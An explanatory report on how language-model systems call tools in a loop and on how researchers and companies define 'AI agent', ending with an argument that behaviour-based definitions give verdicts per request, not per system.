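# Defining AI agents when the same system can act as a tool or as an agent

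## How a language model system carries out a request

"AI agent" is a common name for software that uses artificial intelligence to carry out tasks on a person's behalf, but researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about which software the term covers. Most of the disputed systems rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it receives. These systems take requests in ordinary language. If a user asks one what the weather is like in San Francisco, it looks up one piece of data and answers. If the user then asks it to improve a large computer program, it may work through dozens of steps, choosing each one based on the one before. A fairly simple mechanism produces this range of behavior, which makes the systems hard to classify.

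### The model and its prompt

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Software converts the incoming text into a sequence of these numbers, the model generates new numbers one at a time, each based on all those before it, and software converts the new numbers back into text. The model does nothing else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, a programming system from OpenAI. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) points out that a model has no memory between calls and cannot run itself again after it responds.

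The prompt is all the text the model receives in one call, and the user types only part of it. The developer of the system writes standing instructions ("use a friendly tone") and descriptions of the functions the model can call. In Codex, the surrounding program also adds a note on which folders the model may change and when it must ask permission, and another on which folder the user is working in. The user's request comes next, followed by the results of whatever the system has already done.

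Because the model retains nothing between calls, the surrounding program has to send the earlier conversation again with every new message. The model can interpret a follow-up such as "and tomorrow?" only because the prompt also contains the earlier question about today. Some systems also store notes between conversations and copy the relevant ones into the prompt, which is what "memory" usually means in this field. The model's context window limits how much text the prompt can hold. It is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call.

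### One weather question, step by step

OpenAI (2025) published the text format that its gpt-oss models read and write, with a worked example that starts from the question "What is the weather like in SF?"

The first prompt opens with some general settings, such as the date and how much the model should reason before answering. The developer's instructions follow, together with descriptions of three functions. One finds the user's location, one gets the weather for a single place, and one gets it for a list of places. In simplified form, the description of the single-place function amounts to this:

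```
get_current_weather(location, format)
    location: a city and state, as text
    format:   "celsius" or "fahrenheit" (optional; celsius if left out)
```

The user's question comes last. The model has the description to go on and never receives the code behind it.

The model's output begins with a line of reasoning, "Need to use function get_current_weather." It then produces a second message, which names that function as its recipient and supplies the argument:

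```
to: functions.get_current_weather
{"location": "San Francisco"}
```

This is a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a function and gives the values to run it with. No programmer wrote a rule that "SF" means San Francisco, or that a question about one city calls for the second function and not the third. The message ends with a special token from the model's vocabulary, number 200012 for a tool call or 200002 for a final answer. When the surrounding program receives either token, it stops drawing text from the model.

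So far nothing has happened outside the model. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models). The harness does the running. A harness is the ordinary program around the model that reads its tool calls, executes them and returns the results. It finds the function's name in the text, checks that the call is allowed, and runs the function with "San Francisco" as its input. The function is ordinary code too. In a tutorial, freeCodeCamp's *How to Build Your Own MCP Server with Python*, a weather function sends the city's name to a public weather service and passes back the report, or an error message if the service fails. In OpenAI's example the function returns this:

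```
{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}
```

The harness adds the reasoning, the tool call and the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt, including the instructions and function descriptions, to the model again. The prompt now contains the weather, so the model can produce a sentence such as "It's sunny in San Francisco, about 20 degrees," and close it with the marker for a final answer. The harness then shows the sentence to the user. The question took two calls to the model and one to the weather function, but the user may see only the answer.

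A model can also make up a plausible temperature instead of looking one up, and developers test for this. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* includes a short test in which the system receives a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and fails if it answers without a web search.

### From one call to a loop

A few lines of pseudocode cover everything the harness did for the weather question:

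```
prompt = instructions + tool descriptions + request
reply  = model(prompt)
if reply contains a tool call:
    result = execute(the tool call)
    prompt = prompt + reply + result
    reply  = model(prompt)
show reply to the user
```

A sample program in OpenAI's *Function calling*, which fetches a horoscope, has this shape. It allows one round of tool calls and then prints whatever text comes back. To get a system that can take many steps, a programmer changes one word:

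```
prompt = instructions + tool descriptions + request
reply  = model(prompt)
while reply contains a tool call:
    result = execute(the tool call)
    prompt = prompt + reply + result
    reply  = model(prompt)
show reply to the user
```

In the agentic loop, the model produces an action, receives the result and produces another, until it produces a reply with no tool call. The program does not fix the number of rounds, so the model's output determines when the loop ends.

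Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a slightly longer case, the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model's first tool call runs the tests, and three fail. Next it calls for the contents of two files. In the third round it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth output is plain text reporting the fix, so the loop ends. According to the same guide, a quick question about which files are in a folder might take one or two rounds, and a request to reorganise part of a program can take dozens of tool calls. Bolin mentions the possibility of hundreds. (The sequels to this, including how far the request itself accounts for the difference, are a matter for experiment.)

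A run is everything a system does in response to one request, up to and including the final answer. The industry has several other words for this, and their meanings conflict. Bolin uses "turn" for the whole process from user input to final reply, while Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop. "Harness" is also used inconsistently. Hugging Face notes that some people use it for everything except the model, while others use a separate word, "scaffolding", for the instructions and tool descriptions. This report uses the broader meaning of "harness" because it is simpler.

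The model's output determines what happens next in a run, but only within limits the developer sets. A developer can set a maximum number of rounds or a maximum cost, though both limits are off by default in Anthropic's kit. With a limit of two rounds, the repair of auth.ts would have stopped before the edit. OpenAI lets developers force the model to call a particular function, or forbid tool calls altogether. Permissions are applied within the loop, so if the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as though it were the function's result. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries another approach or tells the user that it could not proceed.

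A system, in this sense, is the model together with its harness, tools, memory and permissions, as they stand before a request arrives. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of harness design, makes the same distinction. It treats the goal and the surroundings as things that shape a particular run, not as components of the system.

### Requests that nobody listed in advance

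For most of the history of computing, a person could ask a program only for what its designer had provided for in advance. Shneiderman (1986), in *Seven plus or minus two central issues in human-computer interaction*, listed five main ways of addressing a computer: menus, forms, command languages, natural language, and direct manipulation (pointing at objects on a screen). A weather program with a menu would show a list of cities. One with a form would have boxes for the city and the date. One with a command language would accept something like `weather SFO today`, with the arguments in a fixed order, and reject any line that didn't fit the pattern.

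A system that accepts ordinary language may still handle only a fixed list of requests. *JUPITER* (Zue, Seneff and colleagues, 2000) describes a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that gave weather forecasts over the telephone. According to Speech Technology's *Beyond Recognition, to Understanding*, callers could speak naturally and the system covered about 500 cities. But weather was its only subject. Shneiderman had suspected in 1986 that natural language might work best in this kind of setting, where the subject is narrow and the user already knows it.

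Voice assistants kept the same arrangement. Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills* explains that a developer building a "skill" for the assistant Alexa defines the requests it can handle, called intents, and supplies sample phrases for each. Amazon's *5 ways to build a better interaction model for your Alexa skill* gives the example "what will the weather be {Date}", where the user's spoken words fill the slot in braces as typed text would fill a box on a form.

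A language model does not limit users to a fixed list of requests. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with a calculator, whose functions are all fixed beforehand. The model imposes no structure on what people type, accepts goals at any level of detail, and is not confined to tasks that someone programmed. An unstructured prompt is a request in free-form language, with no fixed format or list of permitted commands. A prompt typed into the same text box can be as narrow as the San Francisco question, or it can state a goal and leave the steps to the system, as in "find me somewhere sunny to spend the weekend, and plan the trip".

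Users can type any request into an empty text box, but unlike a menu, the box doesn't show them what they can ask for. Subramonyam and colleagues call the gap between what a person wants and the prompt they manage to write the "gulf of envisioning". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts this gulf among the core challenges of designing these systems and describes written prompts as the standard way of using them.

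Only the list of tools remains. The developer in OpenAI's example described three functions, and the harness will not execute any others. Each description also specifies what a valid call looks like. Xu (2026) notes in *AI Agent Systems* that such descriptions turn open-ended text into typed actions, which software can check before executing them. The model's calls to the harness must therefore follow a set format, though the user's requests no longer have to.

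But a list of functions limits the system much less than a list of requests does. Deno's *Anthropic tool use* gives a model one function, which returns the weather for one city, and then asks it to compare Tokyo and Oslo. The model has no function for comparing cities, but it can call the weather function twice and make the comparison in its answer. Some functions are also far broader than a weather lookup. Bolin's sample list of tools for Codex includes a weather forecast and a function that runs commands on the user's computer. When a function like that is on the list, the designer knows what every call will look like but little about what the calls will do.

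### Two meanings of "tool"

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool, in the sense used so far, as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model uses the tool by generating the call and its arguments. The paper sorts tools by what they do. Some, like a weather lookup, collect information. Others change things, like a function that publishes a post on a website, or compute, like a calculator. A single tool can do more than one of these.

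The word "tool" also has an older, everyday sense, in which the whole system is the tool and a person uses it as they would a calculator. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, uses both senses. There, "tool" usually means a function, and the tests count tool calls. But when the guide recommends ways to score success, it suggests one measure for tools and a stricter one for agents, and in that passage "tool" means a kind of product.

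It helps to use "tool" only for the function and to describe the everyday sense as a way of acting. A system acts as a tool when it carries out a narrow request in one or a few steps that the request determines. It acts as an agent when it chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal, adjusting to the results. A system calls functions in both cases, so function calling does not distinguish them. Codex, with the forecast function on its list, can look up tomorrow's weather in one step and then spend an hour rewriting a program for the next request, without any change to its own code.

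## What definitions of an agent look at

Whether Codex counts as an agent while it looks up tomorrow's weather depends on whether agents are defined by behaviour, capacity or construction. A behaviour-based definition classifies a system by what it does, so applying it means watching the system work or reading the log of a run. A capacity-based definition classifies a system by what it could do if asked, which has to be tested. A construction-based definition can be applied by inspecting the system's parts: the model, the list of tools and the code that connects them. Some authors prefer to rate systems by degree and decline to say where agents begin.

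Published definitions rarely keep to one kind. Often a single small word decides the matter, such as a "can" in front of a verb.

### Sensing and acting

In the 1995 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counted as an agent anything that people can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. An effector is whatever the system acts with, such as a robot's arm or a program's commands. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, quote a description of a "softbot" that uses some commands of the Unix operating system to find things out (such as `ls`, which lists files) and others to change things (such as `mv`, which moves files).

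Russell and Norvig's definition is mainly based on behaviour, since perceiving and acting are things a system does, though it also mentions parts. The definition is very broad. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig probably would not have objected, because they described the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not mean it to separate agents from everything else.

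Their account of a *rational* agent is stricter. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes it from the 2021 edition. For each possible sequence of percepts (everything the agent has perceived so far), a rational agent should select the action with the best expected result on its performance measure, given that evidence and its built-in knowledge. This is a standard for acting well, so a badly designed agent can fall short of it and still be an agent. Because the standard covers every possible sequence, checking whether a system meets it requires knowing how the system would respond to inputs it has never received, which a log of past runs doesn't show.

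Wooldridge and Jennings wanted something narrower than "perceives and acts". They worried that "agent" might become a "noise term" if nobody discussed its meaning, and they separated a weak and a stronger way in which researchers used the word. Under the weak notion, an agent has four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct intervention from people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
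- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding to events.

An observer could check most of these properties by watching the program run. But the last property, that agents are "able to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", describes an ability, and a program could have that ability without showing any initiative for a week. The difference between having the ability and showing it probably mattered little in 1995, when a program that sorted email did much the same thing every time it ran.

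The stronger notion adds that people describe or build the system using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. Almost anything can be described this way. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. The description is consistent, but it "does not buy us anything", because everyone already has a simpler account of how a switch works. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs terms like belief and desire. This excludes the light switch, but it makes agenthood depend partly on how well people understand the mechanism.

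Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions from the early 1990s, repeatedly using a payroll program as a test case. They suspected that each definition was based on the examples its author had in mind. One of the ten, from researchers at Apple, required an agent to be persistent and to serve a specific purpose, which was meant to distinguish agents from "entire multifunction applications". A present-day chat assistant is a multifunction application, so it would not count as an agent under this definition.

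Franklin and Graesser's own definition is based almost entirely on behaviour. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output doesn't normally change its later input and because after one pass it goes "into a coma, waiting to be called again". A spell checker started by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, since it senses the temperature, switches the heating and then senses the result. Franklin and Graesser accepted that any definition carries this risk, and suggested adding further properties, such as learning or mobility, to pick out more useful classes.

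The definition also makes agenthood depend on the environment. Under it, a robot whose only sense is vision is not an agent in a room without light. The same machine can therefore be an agent in one place and not in another, so anyone applying the definition has to specify the environment first.

### Who decides the next step

Large language models (LLMs) let developers draw a more practical distinction between programs whose steps a programmer has fixed and programs in which the model chooses the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, calls the first kind "workflows" and the second "agents". In one of its workflows, a model writes marketing copy and a second call to a model translates it. The program follows that order whatever the copy turns out to be. Agents are "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

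Anthropic calls this an "architectural distinction", which suggests that it depends on how a system is built, and later says that agents are typically just models using tools in a loop. But "dynamically direct" describes what happens during a run. A model running in a loop may direct a long process or answer at once without directing anything. One of Anthropic's own examples also makes the distinction less clear. In a workflow it calls orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks up the task and hands the pieces to other models, without a programmer having listed the pieces beforehand.

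Since 2024, LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has similarly defined an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its instructions. The definition is construction-based because anyone who can read the code can check for a branch or a loop that depends on the model's output. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, restates the definition for LangChain and contrasts it with definitions about pursuing goals or directing processes. Those definitions "describe behavior", Ou writes, while a team building a product can simply ask whether the model chooses the next step.

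Ou then turns the definition into a scale, on which a system is more agentic the more of the control flow the model decides. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, tie a scale of this sort to single lines of code:

```
print_llm_output(llm_response)                    simple processor
if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()        router
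run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)    tool call
while should_continue(): execute_next_step()      multi-step agent
create_code(user_request); execute()              fully autonomous agent
```

A system's place on the scale depends on its code, not its behaviour. A weather system whose harness contains the `while` loop belongs on the fourth line even if it never gets a request that takes more than one lookup. Mitchell and colleagues, however, define "AI agent" by capacity, as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning environments in which the same action can have different results. To apply that definition, one has to give the system a task that needs a plan.

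In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison had spent years collecting definitions, including 211 sent in on Twitter, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups. The chosen definition describes the agentic loop, and it includes a goal because the loop has to stop at some point. Willison left out "set by a user" because in some systems another model sets the goal. Read literally, the definition describes what a system does, since "runs" is a verb of behaviour. It can also be read as describing how a system is built, because Willison expects a developer who uses the word "agent" to be "wiring up tools to an LLM".

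OpenAI's wording has varied more. Its *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". This definition is based on behaviour, since a system accomplishes a task by doing something. A press pack for OpenAI's October 2025 developer conference, quoted by Willison, says that an agent "can do work independently on behalf of the user", and *A business leader's guide to working with agents* says that agents "can plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal". Under these two definitions, a system that is idle or answering a trivial question may still be an agent, because it only needs to be able to act. *Agents*, OpenAI's page for developers, uses "accomplish" again and then lists an agent's parts: a language model, tools and guardrails.

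Anthropic switched to a different kind of definition more deliberately. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". This definition is based on how the system is built and does not require it to direct a process. The study covered customers' systems that reach Claude through Anthropic's API. The company could see individual tool calls but could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same piece of work, so a definition that depended on long sequences of behaviour would have been useless for that data.

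### Agents by degree

Chan and colleagues avoided the yes-or-no question. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
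- Long-term planning: how far its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads through the bibliographies and writes the notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. They also separate agency from autonomy, since many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but do only what their makers specified. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalogue of agent products, uses the same four characteristics as its "agentic properties".

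Rating a system this way still requires evidence, and the four characteristics call for different kinds. "Can accomplish" refers to the system's capacity. "Acts as if" refers to its behaviour, and directness of impact also has to be judged from behaviour, by seeing whether a person steps in. For long-term planning, one would look at how the developers built or trained the system.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published by OpenAI, focuses more consistently on capacity. It defines "agenticness" as how well a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and splits it into four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the goals are and how wide a range of them the system could achieve, so a system that can answer questions about both programming and law ranks above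 one that sorts texts into those two subjects. Environmental complexity is higher for a program that plays any board game expertly than for one that plays only chess. Adaptability is the ability to deal with the unexpected, which human customer-service staff have and rule-based systems mostly lack. Independent execution is higher in a car that can drive itself under some conditions than in one that always needs a driver.

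Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between "agents" and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and call agenticness "a property rather than a category". This avoids arguments about borderline cases, but a person who has to decide whether a rule about agents applies to a product has no answer unless somebody else picks a cut-off. The white paper also gives no formula for combining the components of agenticness, so there is no fixed way to rank two systems with opposite strengths.

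Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) thought there were enough definitions already, so in *AI Agents That Matter* they grouped the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic into three clusters. The first is the environment and goals: more varied tasks, longer time spans, unexpected changes, and complex goals that come without instructions for reaching them. The second is the user interface and supervision. Systems count as more agentic if people can instruct them in natural language and need to supervise them less. The third is design, which includes tool use, planning, and control flow driven by a language model. Only design can be determined from the code alone. Whether a system takes instructions in natural language also depends on how the developer built it, but the amount of supervision depends partly on the user.

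In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, and use the grades to profile each type of agent.

### Bent's threshold and scale

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines a yes-or-no test with a scale. Bent argues that the term is used too loosely, citing two papers at the same conference that both had "agent" in the title. One linked several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trained programs by trial and error to play hide-and-seek. Bent says benchmarks for agents are also inconsistent, since each reflects its creators' assumptions about what an agent is.

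Bent sets three minimum requirements for a system to be an agent. First, it must have an environmental impact, meaning it should be "capable of taking actions that meaningfully and persistently alter its environment", in ways that an observer or another part of the system can detect. A basic chatbot that turns input into output does not qualify. Second, it must show goal-directed behaviour, pursuing objectives through planning and action over several steps and adapting its goals to the environment. This excludes purely reactive systems, such as a language model that picks each response from the immediate context alone. Third, it must have state awareness, meaning it keeps and updates some representation of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. A model that processes every input afresh does not meet this requirement.

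These requirements are also of different kinds. The first describes a capacity ("capable of"), the second describes behaviour, and the third mostly describes how the system is built, since someone can check its design for a memory.

A system that passes gets a level on each of five dimensions. Bent gives an example for every level:

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
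| Environmental interaction | A factory arm picks up specific parts | A delivery robot finds a way around obstacles | A household robot cooks, choosing utensils for each recipe |
| Goal complexity | An inventory system adjusts to urgent orders | A project assistant balances deadlines, staff and resources | A teaching system forms abstract goals, such as critical thinking, and plans towards them |
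| Temporal coherence (memory and consistency over time) | A smart home remembers recent preferences | A personal assistant keeps track of tasks across conversations | A research system connects new results with failures from months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier improves through periodic retraining | A quality-control system adjusts to new product variations as it works | A traffic system transfers strategies between districts |
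| Autonomy | A trading system follows preset fallback plans | An inspection drone switches to another inspection procedure when its main sensors fail | A factory controller devises new procedures for an unfamiliar breakdown |

Bent rates a personal assistant built on a language model as intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold. Bent rates a robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold for interaction and goals, but intermediate for autonomy and temporal coherence, the latter because it stores maps and its cleaning history. These ratings are judgments about documented features, and Bent leaves measurement to future work.

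Bent draws the boundary somewhat inconsistently. Bent excludes older expert systems (programs that apply a fixed set of rules) partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent even though it cannot learn either.

Bent also responds to people who prefer a loose definition of "agent." In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote of a "gray zone" between prompting a model once and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps. The concern is that a strict definition might exclude useful research in that zone. Bent replies that the word has become so broad that it hinders research, and that the five dimensions allow for differences among the systems that count as agents.

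### Three systems under four definitions

The kinds of definition give different results when applied to the same three systems. The first is a thermostat. The second is a fixed script that sends the day's customer emails to a model every evening, always with the same instruction to summarise them, and prints the reply. The third is a chat assistant with an agentic loop and tools for looking up the weather, editing files and sending email.

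| Definition | Thermostat | Script that calls a model once | Chat assistant with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: Franklin and Graesser | Yes: it acts on the room and senses the result | No: its output does not affect its later input | Depends on the run |
| Capacity: Mitchell and colleagues | No: it cannot make plans | No: the script never asks for a plan | Yes, if tests show that it can plan when asked |
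| Construction: Anthropic (2026 wording) | No: it contains no AI | No: the model has no tools | Yes |
| Degree: Shavit and colleagues | Very low, except on independent execution | Low | Much higher, with no cut-off for "agent" |

The first two systems are easy to classify by behaviour because they do much the same thing every time, so it is enough to watch the thermostat for a day or the script for one evening. The chat assistant's behaviour depends on the request. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, it makes one lookup, which doesn't change the weather, then writes a sentence and stops. That is close to the payroll program. When a user asks it to repair auth.ts, it edits the file between two rounds of tests, and the edit changes the result of the second round. In this case it acts over time and affects what it senses later, as Franklin and Graesser required.

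If the weather lookup counted as affecting what the system senses next because its result goes into the prompt, a payroll program that opens and reads a file would also meet the definition. The definition would then no longer separate agents from ordinary programs.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes "simple chatbots" and "single-turn LLMs" because an agent has to use its model to control how the work proceeds. The guide's first code sample creates a "Weather agent" with one function for getting the weather. A later sample asks an agent for the capital of the USA, which a model can answer without calling a function. If the label depends on what a system does, that run resembles the products the guide excludes. OpenAI evidently applies the label to the system as a developer set it up, before anyone has asked it a question.

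Bent comes closest to naming the difficulty, calling language models with access to tools "a significant edge case". Bent says they may become agents if they have a real impact through their tools, maintain a clear state and show goal-directed behaviour, and expects the answer to depend heavily on the implementation. This accounts for two developers who connect the same model to different tools, but not for a single implementation that looks up the weather for one request and repairs a program for the next. An assessor also needs to know the request to decide whether that system pursues objectives over several steps, and a developer who accepts unstructured prompts does not know in advance what users will request.

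## The argument from unstructured prompts

The chat assistant causes trouble for behaviour-based definitions in general, and the reason fits into a short argument:

1. A behaviour-based definition calls a system S an agent if its runs have some property B, such as choosing and carrying out many steps towards a goal.
2. S accepts unstructured prompts, so narrow requests and open-ended requests are both valid inputs.
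3. S's runs have B on some of these requests and lack it on others.
4. So the definition classifies pairs of a system and a request, and gives no single verdict on S.

A behaviour-based definition determines whether a system acts as an agent when given a particular request. Someone who asks whether a product is an agent wants an answer about the product in general. To give that answer, we have to decide which requests count and how much weight each carries, and behaviour-based definitions usually don't specify either.

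### What the premises assume

The first premise describes a common way of writing definitions. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), agency begins when a system selects, orders and revises its behaviour in relation to an aim. Its unit of analysis is "the organized behavioral episode", which may contain many tool calls. *Position* (2026), which calls for behavioural tests of AI, separates "static" systems from "behavioral" ones. A spam filter is static because it maps each input to an output, while behavioural systems make "sequences of decisions based on observations over time". Guo and colleagues ask whether a system sustains a loop in which feedback changes what it does next, so a single call to a model doesn't qualify.

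A spam filter always falls on the same side of these lines, while the chat assistant's side depends on the request.

The argument also works only if B is reasonably demanding. If B only meant receiving input and producing output, every run would have it, so the third premise would be false and the chat assistant would count as an agent in every run. So would every other program, as Franklin and Graesser pointed out. With even a slightly stricter B, the verdict again varies between runs. Wang and colleagues apply Russell and Norvig's definition to language models with tools and conclude that programs which use tools to perceive or change their surroundings are agents, while models that use tools only for computation arguably are not. By that standard, the chat assistant is an agent when it checks the weather but not when it uses a calculator.

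Even a single tool call can count as agent behaviour, depending on its context. According to *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026), a response to a single query becomes agent behaviour only as part of an unfolding task, an interaction or a setting with real consequences. Looking up Saturday's forecast would qualify in the middle of planning a weekend, but probably not on its own.

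An assessor also has to decide what counts as behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies consider only the final output, while others include the actions that led to it. If only the final output counts, a weather report and a finished itinerary are both pieces of text, and the difference between the two runs may disappear. The argument therefore assumes that B concerns the whole run.

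The second premise limits the argument to systems that take free-form requests and try to carry them out, which excludes the thermostat, the script that summarises emails every evening, and JUPITER, whose only subject was the weather. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from traditional software, such as a sorting program, by their ability to adapt to under-specified instructions. An input is valid if the system attempts it, even unsuccessfully, because an assistant that books a hotel in the wrong town has still chosen and carried out many steps.

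The third premise is a modest empirical claim, because one request of each sort is enough to make it true. The weather question and the repair of auth.ts nearly suffice, but a proper test would change only the request.

### Published versions

It is unclear who first made this argument, but several authors have published parts of it. The closest statement may be a footnote in Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy. There, Anthropic describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" but something that emerges in a particular deployment from the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's supervision. This covers much of the argument's conclusion, but only for autonomy. Anthropic avoids the problem for the word "agent" by defining agents as AI systems equipped with tools.

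*Goals, Not Tasks*, a blog post, puts more emphasis on the request. In an informal test, its author kept a model's tools and instructions the same and found that it looked beyond the named topics only when the request stated a goal rather than a task. The post adopts a "behavioral definition", based on what a system does in a session, and adds that even the best architecture "won't behave like an agent" without a goal. The author presents this mainly as advice on writing requests, but if "agent" is also supposed to describe products, the argument's conclusion nearly follows.

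A similar, older argument concerns models without tools. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did not look much like an agent and was more like "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, developed a similar idea. In it, janus argued that a model trained only to predict text has no overall goal of its own, but that different prompts can make it behave like an agent with almost any goal or make it useful as a tool. For janus, the agent is the character that the model simulates, and the model is more like a law of physics. Developers now train models further to carry out requests and connect them to tools, so the essay supports the argument by analogy at most.

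Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. They start from four conditions for agency. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. For each condition, they argue, an observer has to make a choice before giving an answer:

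- The boundary around a person holding a stick might include the stick or leave it out. (Similarly, an observer could count the prompt as part of the agent. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) goes further and holds that the prompt, above all the developer's instructions, is what constitutes an agent.)
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts into the causal model.
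- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal, if the observer allows goals that trivial.
- A fixed rule produces different outputs for different inputs, which looks like adaptation, but the rule itself never changes.

Abel and colleagues call the full set of choices a reference frame and conclude that agency can only be measured relative to one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not an objective feature of anything.

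That objection doesn't apply to the argument from unstructured prompts, because the classification depends on the frame but isn't a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on every choice in the frame will classify the weather run one way and the repair another, and they will agree with each other on both.

### Four ways to get a single verdict

Anyone who wants a single answer to whether S is an agent can add the missing rule. The obvious options are to count S as an agent if it has B on some request, every request, a typical request, or on average.

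An invented example makes these rules easier to compare. Suppose that an assistant receives only two sorts of request. A question about the weather takes 1 tool call, and a request to organise a weekend takes 21. Suppose also that a run has B if it includes at least 3 tool calls, and that under the averaging rule an agent averages at least 3 per run. If p is the share of weather questions, then

```
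average = 1 × p + 21 × (1 − p) = 21 − 20p
```

which comes to exactly 3 when p is 90%. The rules then give these verdicts for three different mixtures of requests:

| Rule | 40% weather (average 13.0) | 90% weather (average 3.0) | 95% weather (average 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on some request | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| B on every request | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| B on the typical (median) run | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
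| At least 3 calls on average | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |

The assistant is the same in every column, but the verdict under the averaging rule flips when the share of weather questions rises from 90% to 95%. For that to happen, only five users in a hundred have to ask about the weather instead of asking for a weekend plan, as they might in a wet week. An average of 2.0 calls is also an odd basis for a verdict, because this assistant always makes either 1 call or 21.

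The result also depends on whether one counts runs or tool calls. If 95 of a hundred requests are weather questions and five are weekend plans, they lead to 200 tool calls, 105 of which come from the weekend plans. A sample of runs would then be mostly weather lookups, but weekend planning would make up slightly more than half of a sample of tool calls. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls for part of its study and warns that this over-represents customers' systems that make many calls in sequence.

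In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming system, the median run lasted about 45 seconds. A run, which Anthropic calls a "turn", ends whenever Claude stops, including to ask a question. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the run length at the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Almost every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same. A rule about typical runs would therefore have missed almost all of this change, even though Anthropic considers the longest runs the most revealing part of the data. Duration is an imperfect stand-in for B, as Anthropic acknowledges, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

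After mid-January the longest runs became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the number of users had doubled, bringing in a wider variety of work, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks. Both are guesses, but neither involves a change to the system.

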